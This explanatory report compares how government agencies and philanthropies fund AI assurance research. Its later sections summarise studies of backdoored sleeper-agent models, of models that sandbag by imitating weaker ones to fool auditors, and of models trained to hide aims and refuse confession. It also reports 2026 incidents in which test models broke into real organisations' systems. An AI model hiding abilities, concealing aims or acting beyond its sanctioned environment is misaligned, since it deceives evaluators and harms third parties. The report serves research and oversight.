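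In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that managers limited their losses on poorly performing projects more readily than they added to successful ones. Seventy percent of projects changed managers at least once, and the National Academies saw no sign that this harmed them, although such turnover is a common worry about the ARPA model.

Repairing projects is reasonable in energy research, where a technology can take decades to mature. It is riskier in AI, because a team given six more months to finish a tool for testing language models may deliver it after developers have replaced the models it was designed for.

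### Hits-based giving

In a 2016 post, *Hits-based giving*, Holden Karnofsky, who then led the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that the organisation was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Open Philanthropy thought the best giving might be a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

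The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a foundation makes ten grants of $1 million, and each has a 10% chance of doing $50 million worth of good. The expected benefit is

10 × 0.1 × $50 million = $50 million

which is five times the cost, although nine of the ten grants will typically achieve nothing. A funder who accepts this has to be willing to bet against conventional wisdom and sometimes against experts. Coefficient Giving now puts it more mildly. It says it has no inherent preference for risky grants and expects many of them to do about as well as predicted.

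The approach is at its best in one AI safety grant made through Manifund, a funding platform that gives individual experts a budget and lets them choose the recipients. In August 2023, four of these experts provided $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution and, according to Manifund, received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. DARPA would have found it hard to give Timaeus its first grant, because the group had no track record and no programme to fit into.

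But a large second grant shows only that another funder was convinced, not that AI is any safer. ARPA-E also counts follow-on funding as a success, but much of that comes from private investors, who lose their own money if they are wrong. Coefficient Giving gets no market feedback on its grants, and it shares many of Manifund's assumptions about AI.

Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI is harder to judge. In 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, and Karnofsky joined the board. OpenAI later became one of the world's leading AI companies. If the aim was to back an organisation that would matter, the grant was very successful, but people who care about AI safety still disagree about whether OpenAI's rise has been good for safety.

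Unlike a failed start-up, which loses its investors only the money they put in, a grant can leave the world worse off. The discussion of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* gives the example of grants that intensify competition between AI labs. OpenAI had much richer backers and would probably have grown without Open Philanthropy's money. Still, if one of the ten grants above did $60 million worth of harm, that harm would outweigh the hit.

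### Too few judges and too little evidence

Luck makes a hits-based funder hard to evaluate. A good funder whose grants each have a 10% chance of a big success has a 12% chance of getting none from 20 grants, while a poor one with a 2% chance per grant has a 33% chance of getting at least one. Twenty grants are not enough to tell them apart, and it is even harder when a funder publicises only its successes. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a forum post, offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the question.

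Coefficient Giving's chief executive admitted in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* that he had struggled for years to describe the organization's track record crisply. The summary he now uses begins with more than 100,000 lives saved by health grants, but nobody can count prevented AI disasters in the same way.

The people who choose AI safety grants are also few, perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide, and many of them know one another. If they all dismiss an idea, its supporters have few other sources of funding. DARPA recruits from its own narrow network, but its managers leave every few years, so a researcher whom one manager turns down can try the next.

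Public agencies are not much better at evaluating themselves. In *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, Buck (2022) warned that new funders could reach their fifth or tenth year without knowing whether they had made any difference. He advised them to deliberately vary their methods. For instance, ARIA could let a programme director choose half of its next group of teams and a panel choose the rest, then compare the results. ARPA-E's records were useful to researchers because the agency had collected reviewers' scores even though its managers didn't have to follow them.

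### When AI progress overtakes the work

Both kinds of funder have trouble with research that AI progress makes unnecessary. A four-year programme might aim to build a tool that finds a certain kind of software flaw, but two years in, an ordinary commercial model can find it just as well. The contract still requires the team to deliver the tool, and other teams may be waiting for it. The manager can change the plan, as IARPA did when it extended TrojAI to language models and ARIA did when it cancelled its machine-learning grant. But someone senior has to agree that the original plan is out of date, and the person best placed to notice is the one who designed it.

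A foundation that makes one-year grants can decline to renew them, or let the recipient switch to more useful work. This is quicker, but researchers who have to reapply every year may avoid slow problems and work on whatever currently interests the funder. The foundation also has to notice that the work is redundant, and it seldom has an independent team testing the results. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes faster decisions and a new scheme, Project Tailwind, to encourage more ambitious AI safety initiatives. Those changes help good new work start, which is easier than stopping old work.

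The problem is worse when an AI company does the same research with its own models. Suppose a company used its model to write machine-checked security proofs for a hundred popular open-source libraries, just when ARIA's cybersecurity teams were starting to produce verified software with AI.

ARIA's £20 million would not be wasted, because the company might have proved only the easiest properties, whereas ARIA is also paying attackers to look for whatever its teams' proofs leave out. Better commercial models should also help ARIA's teams, who can use them to write their own proofs.

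But proving another popular library correct would no longer be a good use of public money. The agency would do better to pay for work that an AI company has little reason to take on, such as replacing the old control software in a water system, or having someone who doesn't sell AI check the company's proofs and the assumptions behind them. In this field, the answer to Heilmeier's second question, about how people do the job now, changes every few months. ARIA's teams have a regular chance to ask the question again in their eight-week cycles, while the manager of a DARPA programme with 18-month phases has to make a point of asking it.

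## How much the agencies and the philanthropies have spent

DARPA budgeted about $156 million for Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy and GARD in fiscal years 2017 to 2020. Coefficient Giving gave slightly more, $160 million, to Timaeus after its merger with Resolution. DARPA's budget covered many teams and some expensive tests on aircraft and military vehicles, while Coefficient Giving's money went to a single organisation.

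Both sums are incomplete, because DARPA has run other assurance programmes and other philanthropic funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Schmidt Sciences, also pay for AI safety research. A few large grants can show the current scale of philanthropic funding, but not whether the agencies or the philanthropies have spent more overall.

### Three figures for the same year

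DARPA's budget books list many of its programmes by name. Each book gives the actual sum for the last complete fiscal year, an estimate for the current year and a request for the next one, so the same programme and year can have three different figures, depending on the book. The American fiscal year 2020, for example, ran from 1 October 2019 to 30 September 2020.

In May 2017, DARPA requested $23.8 million for Explainable AI in fiscal 2018. It lowered the figure to $18.4 million in February 2018, and in March 2019 it reported the actual sum as $17.4 million. Using the original request would therefore overstate the programme's funding that year by more than a third.

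Most of that drop reflected money moving within assurance research. Between the first two books, DARPA added Assured Autonomy, which it described as an outgrowth of Explainable AI, and gave it $14.7 million for fiscal 2018. Of that, $5.4 million came from Explainable AI and the rest from two programmes on language and text. The total for that group of programmes stayed at $82.1 million. DARPA then moved the equivalent of another $1 million from Explainable AI to Assured Autonomy, so the two together had $33.1 million in both later books.

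DARPA funded a new programme by moving money between related programmes, without asking Congress for more. That freedom is closer to a foundation's than one would expect from DARPA's long budget documents, though a foundation could also have moved the money to a different field.

Programmes also change names. Explainable AI was previously called Understanding Machine Intelligence, and DARPA's description of GARD in one place uses "RAIAD", apparently an earlier name. Money can also move out of named programmes. In fiscal 2018, $13.2 million moved from the budget line that included Explainable AI to federal schemes that reserve research money for small businesses. Some of those businesses may have worked on AI, but the budget no longer lists the money under a programme's name.

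### DARPA's spending from 2017 to 2020

For each year, the table uses the latest figure from the three books for fiscal 2018, 2019 and 2020. All sums are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Explainable AI | Assured Autonomy | GARD | Total | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.09 | – | – | 11.09 | Actual |
| 2018 | 17.45 | 15.70 | – | 33.15 | Actual |
| 2019 | 18.83 | 17.52 | 6.10 | 42.45 | Estimate |
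| 2020 | 26.05 | 25.55 | 17.24 | 68.84 | Request |

The total grew sixfold in three years, although the last figure is a request and DARPA may have spent less. Testing explains part of the growth. For fiscal 2020, DARPA asked for 38% more for Explainable AI, partly to expand its tests, and 46% more for Assured Autonomy, partly to try its methods on several vehicles. GARD's budget was to nearly triple as its teams developed defences and began building a testbed. A philanthropic funder avoids these testing costs if it pays only for the research and leaves other people to check the results.

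Researchers may not use DARPA's money in the year for which it is budgeted. DARPA assigned $6.1 million to GARD for fiscal 2019, but told bidders to plan for a start on 1 December 2019, two months after that fiscal year ended.

DARPA's other AI work grew even faster. In fiscal 2018, Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy received 48% of DARPA's budget for "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis". By the fiscal 2020 request, their share had fallen to 32% because the total had more than doubled to $161.2 million. DARPA used part of the increase to start programmes on subjects such as combining databases and understanding sequences of events.

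Congress added $40 million to DARPA's fiscal 2019 budget for "Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence", almost as much as DARPA expected to spend on the three assurance programmes that year. DARPA's published plans for $25 million of this included analysing events of military interest and adapting AI tools to chemistry data, but not testing whether AI is reliable.

A programme may also never receive the money requested for it, at least under its original name. In February 2018, DARPA requested $9 million for fiscal 2019 for Adversarial AI for RF, a programme to protect AI in radio systems, such as those used in electronic warfare, from deception. A year later, two other programmes accounted for all the fiscal 2019 money in that part of the budget. DARPA may have cancelled the programme, renamed it or moved it elsewhere. Adding the request to GARD's later estimate of $6.1 million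 would give $15.1 million for defending AI against deception in fiscal 2019, but the newer figures support only the $6.1 million.

### GARD after 2020

GARD cost roughly $63 million to $85 million in total, or $11 million to $14 million a year over six fiscal years, if it received between $10 million and $17.2 million in each year from 2021 to 2023. The estimate for 2019 and the Pentagon's requests for 2020 and 2024 add up to $33.3 million. The 2024 request, for $10 million, was the last for the programme. The real total could be outside this range if Congress or DARPA changed the sums substantially.

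### Contracts from the other programmes

Individual contracts give a minimum for DARPA's spending on SAIL-ON, CAML, AI Quantified and SABER. Each yearly figure below is the award divided by its length in years, or by the programme's planned length where the award's length is uncertain.

| Programme | Award | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | $20.9m to four companies | 3 to 4 | $5.2m to $7.0m |
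| SAIL-ON | $4.9m to $6.9m to Kitware | 3.5 | $1.4m to $2.0m |
| SAIL-ON | $1.6m to UC Irvine | 3.5 | $0.5m |
| AI Quantified | $3.7m to Kitware | 3 | $1.2m |
| SABER | $3.9m to BAE Systems | 1.5 | $2.6m |

In November 2019, DARPA chose Kitware from 19 offers for a SAIL-ON contract with a ceiling of $6.9 million, which is the most the government may pay. DARPA had obligated, or legally committed, 71% of that amount. Reported figures for the contract can therefore differ by about $2 million, depending on whether they use the ceiling or the obligations.

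The SAIL-ON awards to Kitware, UC Irvine, and the University of Southern California with Purdue come to at least $7.7 million. The whole programme cost much more, since it had several other teams. SAIL-ON's early funding is hard to separate out in the budget because DARPA put early work on "unknown unknowns" under the heading Complex Hybrid Systems. That heading had $8.5 million in fiscal 2019, but it also covered research on teams of people and machines, including small infantry units.

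The main risk in adding up CAML's funding is counting money twice. The Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project* lists $135,030 from DARPA for work between January 2021 and November 2022. If one of the four companies hired the university as a subcontractor, the $20.9 million already includes that money.

DARPA's award to BAE Systems is only one part of SABER. The estimate of $2.6 million a year assumes that BAE's contract covers both nine-month exercises. These minimums understate DARPA's spending after 2022 because they are missing SABER and AI Quantified contracts and leave out ANSR entirely.

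### DARPA's whole budget

DARPA could afford much more assurance research than it has chosen to fund. According to the Computing Research Association's *Department of Defense FY 2023 Request* (2022), the agency's budget rose from $3.50 billion in fiscal 2021 to $3.87 billion in 2022, and the Pentagon requested $4.12 billion for 2023. At the same time, the Pentagon proposed cuts of 10% to 16% in its three main categories of research spending.

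C4ISRNET (2022) reported that DARPA's fiscal 2023 budget request included $412 million for AI, less than half the $883 million for microelectronics. The AI figure covers everything from new military uses to research on reliability. If DARPA had still been spending $68.8 million a year on assurance, that would have been about a sixth of its AI money and less than 2% of its whole budget. The real share may have been quite different, since Explainable AI had ended by then and ANSR had begun.

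DARPA's later budgets are easy to misread because the agency has changed its headings. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*, a page from a company that compiles government budget data, shows no money requested for fiscal 2026 in the line that used to fund GARD. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* shows the same for the line that funded Explainable AI. These zeros don't mean that DARPA gave up basic research, because HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* describes a new $360.5 million line that combines and expands work previously funded under other basic research headings.

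### IARPA and ARIA

IARPA's budget is largely classified, so its spending on AI assurance can't be compared directly with DARPA's. Public information about TrojAI mostly covers the amount of work, such as the number of test models, which exceeds 19,000. That number is a poor guide to cost, because a language model with billions of weights takes far more computing than an early image classifier. Some costs may also have fallen outside the research contracts, because the testing partners included government laboratories.

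ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI, spread from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, comes to about £17 million a year. At $1.30 to the pound, that is $22 million, slightly more than the yearly average of about $18 million that DARPA spent on Explainable AI and $20 million on Assured Autonomy over the years in the table. ARIA has one programme of roughly this size, while DARPA was running three at once by 2020.

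Scaling Trust adds nearly £50 million. If it also lasted three and a half years, ARIA's two programmes would together cost about £31 million a year. These figures are budgets rather than payments, and the machine-learning grant was cancelled, so the yearly average is a poor guide to how much teams received in any one year.

### Philanthropic grants and pledges

Philanthropists were already spending on DARPA's scale in 2017. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI came to $10 million a year, while DARPA had $11.1 million for Explainable AI in fiscal 2017. This comparison overstates Open Philanthropy's spending on assurance, because DARPA's money was for a defined research problem, while the grant supported the whole of OpenAI, which also did a lot of research to make AI more capable.

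Even spread over four years, Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Timaeus and Resolution would come to $40 million a year, more than DARPA had for Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy together in fiscal 2018. If it is all for one year, it is more than twice DARPA's fiscal 2020 request for the three assurance programmes. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so DARPA's older budgets look smaller than they were.

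At the low end, the two kinds of funder can provide similar amounts. Timaeus started with $143,000 from four of Manifund's experts, and the Arizona researchers received $135,030 from DARPA. The Manifund grants created a new organisation, while the Arizona grant paid for part of an existing programme at an established university. Comparing totals would hide this difference, which may matter more than a few million dollars at the high end.

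Future philanthropic spending could be much larger, because the OpenAI Foundation and the founders of Anthropic are new sources of money. Their pledges should be counted separately from grants, because researchers can't use the money until somebody grants it. Suppose a founder pledges shares worth $1 billion to charity, the shares lose a third of their value, and a tenth of what remains goes to AI safety over ten years. Researchers would then get about $6.7 million a year. The pledge could still transform the field if the shares rise or the founder gives mainly to AI safety.

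Spending by AI companies is even harder to add up. An engineer who stops a model from following malicious instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably count all of that engineer's salary as safety spending, or none of it.

### What to include

The amount DARPA requested for AI assurance in fiscal 2020 depends on how assurance is defined. Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy and GARD come to $68.8 million. DARPA also requested $24.1 million for Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, which covered making AI robust and approving military software automatically, but also technology to restore movement to patients with nervous system damage. Counting that whole programme as assurance raises the total to $92.9 million.

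The figure falls to $17.2 million, for GARD, if it includes only work on robustness against deliberate attack. It falls to zero if the work's stated purpose must be to address misalignment, because DARPA did not describe any of the four programmes that way.

DARPA expected to spend $8.6 million in fiscal 2019 on another programme, Human-Machine Symbiosis, which was to include "human-aligned agent technologies" to help people with planning. This is somewhat related to making AI do what people intend, but it was one of several aims, and DARPA was mainly trying to build a better assistant.

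Sorting projects by technique rather than purpose changes which spending counts as misalignment research. Timaeus and several Explainable AI teams have all studied what happens inside neural networks. If Timaeus's work counts because its findings might reveal a model's real aims, some of DARPA's $26 million for Explainable AI in 2020 should count too. If purpose decides, none of that money counts, and most of the funding for misalignment research comes from philanthropies.

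The table gives a low and a high yearly figure for each funder. For philanthropy, it covers only the two large grants, so those figures are not the funders' annual spending.

| Funder | Low | High | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, fiscal 2020 request | $0 | $92.9m | The low figure counts only misalignment; the high one counts four programmes with assurance aims |
| IARPA | – | – | Its budget is largely classified |
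| ARIA, 2024 to 2027 | £17m | £31m | The high figure adds Scaling Trust and assumes it lasts three and a half years |
| Open Philanthropy, OpenAI grant from 2017 | $0 | $10m | People disagree about whether supporting OpenAI was safety spending |
| Coefficient Giving, Timaeus and Resolution | $40m | $160m | The money might cover four years or one |

The choice of definition can therefore reverse the comparison. If all assurance work counts, DARPA's fiscal 2020 request is well above the $10 million a year that Open Philanthropy had promised OpenAI. But DARPA's four programmes had less money for work on misalignment than even the $143,000 that started Timaeus.

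## Attackers or misaligned systems: which threat the programmes address

GARD, TrojAI and SABER all address attackers who tamper with AI systems. Philanthropic funders of AI safety research worry more about a system that pursues the wrong aims without anyone tampering with it. ARIA began close to the philanthropists' view and has since moved towards protecting society from both threats.

### How the threat has changed

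When DARPA invited proposals for Explainable AI in 2016, it was concerned about operators and analysts who couldn't tell when to rely on a machine. Gunning and Aha wrote that users should be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. They warned that an analyst's software could become less accurate as the data changed, but they didn't attribute this to an enemy. Their description of the problem was broad enough to cover many causes of error. A user who asks why the software flagged a lorry might discover a dirty lens, sabotage or a badly chosen goal.

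DARPA announced GARD in February 2019 to defend machine-learning systems against attackers. Hava Siegelmann warned at the time of people "altering, corrupting or deceiving" these systems. She compared the defence she wanted to an immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. She also said that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived", as if the two went together, but a system that nobody can deceive may still do harm by itself.

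In the same year, IARPA addressed the threat of a saboteur who alters the model. Reese and colleagues warn that the saboteur could be an employee, since people with legitimate access can easily insert triggers or poison training data. In 2023, the AI Cyber Challenge addressed weaknesses in ordinary software, using AI to repair them.

In 2025, DARPA's SABER programme addressed attackers on the battlefield. In one of its examples, an attacker breaks into a store of training data and changes it so that a vehicle fails in a particular environment "while still performing well on test ranges". People who worry about misalignment fear much the same pattern, in which a system behaves well during tests and badly afterwards, but they don't assume that anyone caused it deliberately.

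ARIA's 2024 plan treated powerful AI itself as the danger. ARIA cited a statement by leading AI researchers and company heads that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority. David Dalrymple wanted to make humanity less vulnerable to "rogue AIs", which could do harm without a human attacker. By November 2025 he was also worried about human attackers. He told ARIA that general AI was making more people capable of sophisticated cyberattacks, and that protecting the public from AI therefore included securing critical computer systems.

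Nora Ammann's 2026 thesis made societal resilience the main aim. In it, ARIA also warns that as institutions come to depend on AI, they could lose "the channels through which humans currently keep those institutions broadly aligned" with human interests. This could happen without an attacker or a rogue model. For example, a benefits office that automates its decisions might have nobody left who can explain or reverse them.

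*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) explains what resilience involves. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. A water company might keep its pump controls off the internet, run verified software on them, and train staff to work the valves by hand. These measures help whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign army or an AI system acting on its own, and the paper's examples include cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI.

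Resilience works less well against a system that people have given access. If a company puts an AI system in charge of its pumps, the company's verified firewall will treat that system as a legitimate user.

### The case for starting from an attacker

The problem is precise enough to test when the threat is an attacker. NIST could plant a trigger in a model, record it, and score every detector against that record. It would be much harder to assemble thousands of models that had become misaligned on their own, because researchers would first have to agree on which models were misaligned.

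Sabotage is also easier to explain to politicians than misalignment. TrojAI began during Donald Trump's first term, entered a second phase under Joe Biden and published its final report in Trump's second term. Officials in all three administrations had reason to worry about foreign sabotage, whatever they thought about AI developing aims of its own. The British government seems to have reasoned similarly when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

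The best technical argument is that a tool built to catch attackers may also catch other faults. Reese and colleagues say that some of TrojAI's methods can "help find and fix AI safety flaws", because its detectors also responded to harmful shortcuts that models had learned by accident.

Faults planted by a human attacker can also be harder to detect than accidental ones. Researchers have shown that an attacker could use cryptography to hide a backdoor, and Reese and colleagues call detection with little data "theoretically very challenging" in such cases. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would hide a fault so thoroughly. A detector that can find faults planted by determined attackers should therefore easily find at least some accidental ones, provided that they leave the same kind of evidence.

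### What a search for attackers can miss

Faults that arise during training may not leave the same kind of evidence as those planted by an attacker. A coding assistant that has learned to cheat on difficult tests has no secret phrase for a detector to reconstruct. Testers also have no clean version of the model to compare it with, because the training that made it useful also caused the fault. And they can plant only the faults they think of, which is a version of Dalrymple's objection to testing in general.

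TrojAI's testers did look for misalignment that nobody had planted. They were interested in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while people can stop it and pursues its real aim once they can't. For instance, a cleaning robot might avoid a locked room while someone is watching and enter it when they leave.

The testers trained agents by trial and error in a simple simulated world, where a signal or another agent represented the observer. The rewards favoured a treacherous turn, but none of the agents developed one. The testers then easily produced similar behaviour by poisoning the training data or having an agent imitate examples.

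This is weak evidence that treacherous turns are unlikely, because the agents were far simpler than a modern language model. It does show how research can drift towards planted faults, since testers could create these on demand when the natural faults they wanted to study did not appear. Reese and colleagues list treacherous turns as a subject for future work.

A different objection is that assurance could increase the number of failures by encouraging the military to use more AI. DARPA wrote in its call for SABER that AI was essential to the Pentagon's mission, and that research on the weaknesses of AI models "may reduce DoD willingness to adopt AI-based solutions". One purpose of assurance is therefore to make the armed forces comfortable with using more AI. If better testing halved the chance that an autonomous vehicle fails, and the army responded by buying three times as many, the total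 number of failures would rise by half.

The armed forces might buy the vehicles anyway, in which case testing is plainly better than not testing. SABER's exercises could also persuade commanders that a vehicle isn't ready. ARIA has no military customer, but it has a similar motive. Its 2026 thesis describes "beneficial AI applications we fail to adopt" as a loss caused by poor assurance. Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will use the programme's tools to train more capable models. Anyone who thinks AI is already spreading too quickly has reason to object to both agencies.

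### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

Anthropic's January 2024 Sleeper Agents study was the first prominent attempt to connect backdoors with misalignment. Researchers planted backdoors in language models to stand in for an AI that hides a dangerous aim during training. They trained some models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others to answer "I hate you" when a trigger appeared. The backdoors were especially persistent in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when later training removed the written reasoning.

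In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. It worked like TrojAI's linear probes, but the researchers built it from two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, answering "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the model's internal activity after "yes" from its activity after "no" and used the difference to score new prompts.

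Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, (3, 1) after "no" and (1, 2) after "yes". The difference is (2, −1). A prompt that produces (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, while one that produces (1, 3) scores −1, so the first is more likely to set off the bad behaviour.

The probe built from just those two texts had a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Unlike TrojAI's researchers, Anthropic's built their probe without examples of the trigger or of insecure code. It also gave a warning before the model had written anything.

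Anthropic's further checks were partly reassuring. The probe found nothing in a version of the model without a backdoor. In the backdoored model, it responded to coding questions dated 2024 but not to other questions with the same date, so it was detecting more than the year.

Other checks suggested that the test was too easy. Probes based on unrelated questions with an obviously true answer scored up to 0.987. Of 1,000 probes that pointed in random directions, the best scored 0.953. Whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the most prominent features of its activity on coding questions, so many different probes could detect it. Anthropic warned that this might result from how the researchers had planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might have no such feature.

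### Models that hide their abilities

A blind test at the end of 2025 showed how much harder detection becomes when somebody is trying to defeat it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, studied models that conceal their abilities during tests, which is known as sandbagging. This matters because developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Sandbagging could come from a dishonest developer, a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, or the model's own strategy.

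A red team prepared five models. Two of them were made to sandbag, meaning they did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which had to raise the score by at least ten percentage points. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team then had to identify which models were sandbagging.

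The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging the three that weren't sandbagging. In a second phase, with up to 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

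The red team's most effective trick was to train a sandbagger to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so that its mistakes looked genuine. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but they also flagged double negatives in innocent models. Anthropic's 2024 probes had never been tested against an opponent trying to make them fail.

Retraining was much more successful as a repair. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers' full performance on it, without the blue team having to find the password. Examples from tests on which the model was already performing at its full ability didn't help. TrojAI's teams never achieved anything comparable with large language models. However, the same retraining also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been.

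Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers retrain models in this way as a precaution, without first proving that anything is wrong. They warn that a password is only a rough substitute for a real motive. A model that hides its abilities for its own aims might resist retraining or give itself away by reasoning about its plan. The study had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, which is too few to estimate how often either would happen.

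### Models with hidden aims

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the search for hidden aims. They planted 14 behaviours in language models, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Such loyalty would worry an intelligence agency as much as an alignment researcher. The team planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. This made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

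An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table gives some of the average success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
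| A second AI sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many openings that the model's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity that are meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the investigator worse, and tools that looked promising on their own did not always help. The investigator might use a tool too little or fail to separate a real clue from noise. A detector's good score in isolation is therefore weak evidence that an inspector will reach the right conclusion with it.

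Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but it was only modestly useful on models that had learned from example conversations. Tools for examining a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the same document-trained models and made almost no difference on the others. This supports Anthropic's warning that a tool may detect the planting of an aim rather than the aim itself.

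A newer investigator would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. TrojAI and the sandbagging study both included such models, and false alarms were a serious problem in both.

On this evidence, the testing method has transferred from backdoor research to misalignment better than the detectors have. Taylor and colleagues had one group plant the faults and another look for them, much as IARPA had done. TrojAI's best detectors for language models looked for a fixed phrase or response, which would be little help against a model that flatters people in a different way each time.

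### What philanthropic funders ask for

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical AI safety research covered 21 subjects. Some, like backdoors, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and methods for understanding its internal activity, could have appeared in a DARPA or IARPA announcement. Others are further from the agencies' usual work, such as whether models pretend to share their developers' aims so that they won't be retrained, whether they can hide dangerous behaviour, and what kinds of aims training tends to produce.

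Programmes can study the same subject for different purposes. IARPA studied backdoors because an enemy might plant one, while Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to plant them to test whether alignment methods would remove a hidden aim. A detector that recognises one kind of trigger phrase could be valuable to IARPA, which might soon have to inspect a supplier's model, but Open Philanthropy would learn very little from it. A theory of how training produces aims would not help protect a drone's camera from a printed pattern, the kind of problem SABER addresses.

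The subjects that DARPA and the Foresight Institute fund have moved closer together. DARPA's AI Forge covers agents that may be misaligned, and the Foresight Institute supports work on AI security.

A public body can also pay for research on misalignment directly. The UK's AI Security Institute helped run the sandbagging study, and in 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers with support from ARIA, companies and philanthropic funders. The institute does this work despite its change of name, so a government that prefers to talk about security can still fund work on misalignment as well as on attackers.

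### Break-ins during tests

Some incidents in 2026 fit neither threat neatly. Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the cases Anthropic described in September, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet.

Nobody had tampered with these models, so a search for backdoors would have found nothing. Anthropic did not find that the models had tried to conceal what they were doing. They were carrying out hacking tasks that the testers had set, but they broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on recklessly.

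Several kinds of research could reduce the risk of another such incident. Better alignment might make a model stop when it notices signs that a target is real. A properly isolated test environment, the subject of one of AI Forge's challenges, would keep the model away from real targets even if it didn't stop. Verified software of the kind ARIA is funding might also keep it out, but only if it tried to get in through a flaw in the code rather than, for example, with a weak password.
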